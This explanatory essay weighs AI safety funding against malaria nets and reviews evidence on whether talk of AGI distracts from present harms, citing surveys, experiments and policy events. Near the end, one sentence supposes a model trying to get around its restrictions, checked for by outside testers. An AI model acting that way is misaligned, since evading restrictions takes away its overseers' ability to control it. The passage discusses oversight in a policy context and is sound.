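Coefficient Giving reasons similarly. It expects that advanced AI, "if navigated safely", could make the world far richer and reduce the need for health charity. It concludes that it should spend its global health money faster, though it calls this a secondary reason for the $1 billion. Ines, the trustee who wanted to end the malaria grant, also thought AGI would soon make such grants unnecessary. If she is right, the foundation's money can save children from malaria for only a few more years, so it should spend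 more on nets this year.

### Paying for safety instead of speed

Most of this arithmetic changes if the $1 billion goes to making AGI safe. The first difference is that few people work on safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people work on alignment and on keeping AI under human control. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number working on the most important dangers from AI more broadly at a few thousand. Another 100 alignment researchers would increase the first group by 10 percent. A donor would need $83 billion to increase the five companies' capital spending by the same percentage.

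The second difference is that safety work can do good without changing the date of AGI. A billion dollars of nets would save about 240,000 people now alive. To save as many of them, the same sum spent on safety would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 33,000, which is less than a thousandth of the risk if that risk is 5 percent.

This seems a low bar, and the small number of researchers makes it more plausible that extra money would clear it. But GiveWell could test its estimate by comparing families on either side of a border, whereas nobody can compare worlds with and without a particular piece of safety research. Money can also be harder to use in a small field, which may lack experienced people to manage new staff. And some safety work makes AI more useful to customers, which brings in more investment and could bring AGI sooner.

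Even so, donors have better reason to fund AI safety than to fund faster AI development. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable. They have weaker reasons to protect people who aren't their customers, and those people can't easily pay for their own protection. Tomas's argument for moving a million dollars from malaria to AI safety is reasonable, but it depends on an uncertain number. A trustee who gave the million to an AI company instead would add little, because the companies already spend that much every 38 seconds.

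### What 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving do

80,000 Hours began with global poverty. Some of its founders were struck that charities in poor countries can save a life for a few thousand dollars, while health services in rich countries may spend over $1 million. It then considered factory farming, which by its count kills around a trillion animals a year, and later the interests of future generations. In 2016 it wrote that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes. It now ranks the risks of advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems and treats AI as the main priority, but it still tells readers how to help with global health.

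This ranking is a reason to fund AI safety rather than faster AGI development, and it depends on how many other people are working on each problem. As more people move into AI safety, each new person will do less good there, so advice that was right when the field had a thousand researchers may be wrong once it has fifty thousand.

Coefficient Giving still funds both causes. It says it is rapidly expanding its work on advanced AI, and in the same year it made its largest grant ever, which covered $212 million of the $276 million for malaria nets in Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It evidently thinks a funder can take AGI seriously and still work on present problems.

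### Spreading the money

Diminishing returns give a large funder a good reason to support several causes. If the weakest grant in one programme saves a life for $15,000 and the weakest in another saves one for $11,000, moving $1 million from the first to the second saves about 24 more people. The funder should keep moving money until the weakest grants in each programme do equal good per dollar. Coefficient Giving uses this rule within global health, and it gave GiveWell so much more money partly to bring their standards closer together. For the same reason, it now funds health programmes that cost up to $100 for each year of healthy life they save, up from about $50.

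The rule is much harder to apply when comparing malaria nets with AI safety, because the answer depends on guesses about risk and on whether future people count. The numbers longtermists prefer can make safety look thousands of times better than nets, so a funder who followed the highest estimate would give it everything. Some funders avoid this through *worldview diversification*, dividing their money among several reasonable moral outlooks. This does less good if the favoured outlook is correct, but it protects the funder from wasting everything on a mistake. At Coefficient Giving, Alexander Berger counts diversification as a modest extra reason to support GiveWell, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks comparing the weakest grants already accounts for it.

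A person giving $1,000 has less reason to divide it. A gift that small won't use up the best opportunities in any cause, so the donor can give it all to the cause that seems best and rely on other people to support the rest. A donor torn between bed nets and AI safety can still split the money without doing much less good.

Large gifts from others can also change where a donor's next dollar does most good. Lewars sees a reasonable case for some donors to leave global health, since its biggest funder in this circle now has so much to spend. He runs a fund and an advisory business that could gain from donors looking beyond GiveWell, and he tells readers to discount his advice accordingly. He also says that the Against Malaria Foundation, which runs the Congo campaign, could still use much more money.

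GiveWell's plans support him on that. In *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, GiveWell expects to make more than $1 billion in grants in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 to 2032. Its bar for a new grant fell by only a quarter, from 8 times its benchmark to 6, while its grantmaking more than doubled. Many cheap ways to save a child's life still don't have enough donors.

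## Does the promise of AGI draw attention from present problems?

If cheap ways to save a child's life still lack donors, one reason may be that people expect AI to deal with disease later. Critics of AGI argue more broadly that talk of it, whether hopeful or fearful, draws attention, research effort and regulation away from harms that people are suffering now.

To show that the promise of AGI draws attention from present problems, critics need evidence that people would pay more attention to those problems if there were less talk of AGI. People who talk about AGI and do nothing about malaria might have done nothing about malaria anyway. Critics also mean different things by present harms. Most mean the harms of today's AI, such as biased decisions, faked images and lost jobs. Some also mean older problems such as climate change, which matter more to the Hail Mary case. Talk of AGI could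 crowd out one kind of concern without affecting the other.

### The critics' case

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Promoters of earlier technical fixes had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, but promoters of AGI can simply say that it will change everything. The institute cites Eric Schmidt's bet that AI will solve climate change, and thinks such talk hides the need for political will, cooperation between countries and help for people who lose their homes. It argues that fear of AI, much like hope for it, makes AI seem all-powerful and attracts money to the companies that build it.

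The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the program in the 1980s. It was supposed to produce general advances in AI but didn't meet its own goals. This shows that a government can waste money on a promise about AI, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to the poor.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract. If leaders believe a machine will soon bring abundance, they have an excuse not to repair social services today. Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge American data centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The ban would clearly have done harm, since many state laws deal with present dangers such as deepfakes, but the Senate voted 99 to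 1 in July to remove it.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people, is more concerned with how fear of AGI sets priorities. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking what kinds of AI they want and ask only how to control AGI when it comes. They add that longtermist calculations make any present harm look tiny. They also think a focus on distant risks suits companies because it costs them nothing today. This last point applies less to Dario Amodei's proposal for waits between models, which would delay products.

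As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues say that the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about AGI have money and access. To show that they drew attention from present problems, we would also need to know what the senator and the funder would have done otherwise. The funder has since made its largest grant ever for malaria nets.

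### Six traps for AI researchers

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) apply this objection to science. They argue that six problems already make it hard for AI researchers to choose good goals, and that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | Researchers disagree about what AGI is |
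| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals make claims hard to test | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" without checking that it resembles the human ability |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat moral and political choices as technical | A definition of intelligence hides a view about which abilities are desirable |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck decides the goal | Researchers chase top scores on popular tests |
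| Generality debt | People put off deciding what a system is for | Developers promise a system for any task, which engineers can't test under normal conditions |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and other experts have no say | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits |

Generality debt is the trap closest to the Hail Mary case. A government that funds a malaria vaccine has to decide who needs it, how to test it and who will deliver it. If it funds AGI instead, in the hope of ending malaria, it can put off those decisions, but somebody will still have to make them.

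Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many at once, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. For instance, companies could spread their computing power over several kinds of AI research instead of using most of it for AGI.

A rival view is that researchers should keep AGI as the goal but define it better. Some have tried dividing AGI into levels, much as engineers do with self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out success, but they reply that people mostly want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word carries too much hype for a careful definition to fix. If researchers must have a single goal, they say, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

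That goal is at least as vague as AGI, so it fits badly with their demand for specific goals. They also don't measure how much research effort AGI has displaced. And the pursuit of AGI has produced more than hype, since the mathematical results of 2026 came from general-purpose models built by companies pursuing it. Their point about generality debt is still good, because a health ministry can't use a mathematical proof to decide what to buy.

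### Testing fear with headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best experiments on the distraction claim, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The three online experiments took place between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants, chosen at random, read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

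Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the frightening headlines changed the average rating compared with no headlines.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
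| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The frightening headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they made people less worried about immediate harms. The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the one hint of distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment tested for a fall again with more people and found a slight rise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that result makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

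This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes its readers forget about bias or job losses. But Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim only for fear. One group read hopeful headlines, but their paper doesn't analyse whether these made people less concerned about present harms. The experiments also measured opinions, and a person can rate every danger highly, while a legislature with time for one AI bill this year has to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly concludes that the finding doesn't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

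### Hope of a technical fix

The Hail Mary case is mainly a hopeful argument, so experiments on hope are more relevant to it. In one, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about how AI can save energy and help cut carbon emissions, to read about AI's own energy use, or to read nothing.

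The hopeful text raised people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 21 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies fell about 4 points from an average of 42, a drop that could be due to chance. Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, which saves energy, rose by 15 points. The text may therefore have slightly reduced support for regulating AI, but it increased support for a form of climate action. It described tools that people can buy today, so the results may not apply to a promise that AGI will solve the problem later.

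Older experiments tested the effects of faith in science more generally. In *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014), the psychologists Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens report that people behaved in less environmentally friendly ways after reading that science was advancing rapidly. They suggest that people relax when they think somebody else has a problem under control. The AXA Foundation's *Is science always the environment's best friends?* describes one experiment with just over a hundred Amsterdam students and another in which the comparison group read an article that cast doubt on progress. Some of the difference between the groups in that second experiment may therefore have come from pessimism making the comparison group more careful.

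Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the environment or atmosphere to limit global warming, is a closer parallel to AGI because it too promises relief without the hard work of cutting emissions. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found that Americans' support for cutting emissions fell when they were told that geoengineering would leave little else to do, but not when it was described more moderately.

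Most later experiments gave balanced descriptions that included the risks and found little or no fall in support for cutting emissions. Merk and Wagner ran a much larger test, using Facebook appeals that reached about 340,000 people. Mentioning geoengineering or carbon removal made little difference to whether people supported a large environmental charity, except when the messengers and wording were extreme.

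The promise that AGI will cure every disease and end poverty is closer to Raimi's extreme wording than to the balanced wording, so these experiments give some reason to worry about the boldest claims for AGI, but not about careful discussion of what it might do. A more direct test would have some participants read that AGI will soon end malaria, then give all participants real money to divide between malaria nets and other uses.

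Gernot Wagner, who helped run the Facebook experiment, thinks vested interests matter more than public opinion, according to Anthropocene's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024). An oil company doesn't need to persuade the public that geoengineering makes carbon cuts unnecessary if it can persuade a few legislators.

A technical fix can also slow present action even when nobody is misled about it. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) presents an economic model in which geoengineering, once started, is certain to continue. Geoengineering lowers temperatures, so the optimal carbon tax falls, emissions rise and the move to clean energy slows. A government that was sure AGI would soon provide cheap clean power could reasonably relax its climate policy in the same way. Whether this is planning or distraction depends on how likely AGI is to arrive and provide that power.

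In the model, research into carbon removal picks up again if geoengineering might stop suddenly, because only removal can deal with the carbon that has built up in the meantime. Similarly, anyone who thinks AGI might come late or fail has a reason to keep funding ordinary solutions.

### What people think should come first

Surveys give little sign that AGI has captured the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to get people involved in AI policy, report that people rank AI low among political issues. They also find that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting campaigns, while people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as losing their jobs or damage to mental health.

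Americans surveyed in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) were also most worried about a present harm, the use of AI-made photos and audio to manipulate an election. Almost 40 percent were "extremely concerned" about it. The survey asked only about eight specific dangers, so it doesn't show how concern about them compares with concern about poverty or malaria.

The best evidence for that comparison is a survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, most of whom answered in 2023. Cologna et al. (2025) asked them how much priority scientists should give to various goals, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Improving public health averaged 4.49, solving energy problems 4.38 and reducing poverty 4.09. These answers show broad agreement about goals, but the dispute over the Hail Mary case is mostly about how to reach them. The survey included no question about AGI, and someone who believes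 AGI is the fastest route to better health could give the same answers as someone who wants more clinics.

A Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and the phrase "proven safe" is easy to agree with, so I would not treat 64 percent as a precise measure of opposition.

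AI researchers are more divided. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them and asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of nearly 500 researchers in March 2025. Of those surveyed, 77 percent prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, but 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems. The AI Now Institute cites another result from the survey, that 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the advances of 2026, so researchers might answer differently now.

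### Laws, grants and news

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps and check each against events. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

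Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They also point out that executives dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks.

Those who doubt that AGI draws attention from present problems find their best evidence in legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more distant dangers. Searches for AI ethics and funding for groups that work on it also held steady or grew as existential risk became a popular subject.

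These examples count against a strong version of the claim, in which fear of AGI pushes present harms off the agenda. They can't rule out a weaker one, because California might have passed more laws on present harms if nobody had been discussing catastrophe. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper also covers only fear of AGI, not whether hope of AGI has made governments less willing to act.

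Some official attention clearly did shift to existential risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, notes that concern about existential risk from AI had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by 2023. Britain then held an international summit focused on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues counter that a summit naturally deals with global dangers, just as a climate summit deals with warming rather than local air pollution. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a later warning from Britain's House of Lords that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers.

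The evidence on news coverage is thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarming British headlines about AI often had existential themes, but this doesn't show that editors dropped stories about poverty or biased software to make room for them.

Hope of AGI doesn't seem to have caused the cuts in foreign aid. Britain, for example, cut aid to pay for defence. Talk of AGI also didn't stop American voters from complaining about electricity bills and noise when they voted on data centres.

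### Measures that serve both

A common reply to the critics is that nobody has to choose. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people who worry about one danger of AI generally worry about others too. It goes too far in treating Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false, since the experiments didn't measure laws or budgets. Gilardi is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people need to understand both present and future risks.

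Swoboda and colleagues suggest that rules on current harms may also lower existential risk. Suppose a law requires AI companies to let outsiders test new models, to report serious accidents and to pay for the damage they cause. The outside testers could check whether a model discriminates against job applicants and whether it tries to get around its restrictions. The break-in at Hugging Face was both a present harm to a company and a warning about controlling AI, so both sides of the argument have reason to want better containment.

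Reducing present harms and preventing a catastrophe can still conflict as aims. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from a model's training data, which could help with present harms but might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If a regulator can hire only ten specialists, each one who works on data is unavailable to study loss of control.

Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on existential risk could inform each other in theory. They think cooperation breaks down when one side treats existential risk as more important than any present harm. But legislators can vote for a testing law without settling that dispute, since either concern is a reason to support it.

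The reply is less useful for problems that AI didn't cause. Testing AI models doesn't help a child with malaria. Faster drug trials and better clinics would serve both aims, but a government would still have to find the money for them.
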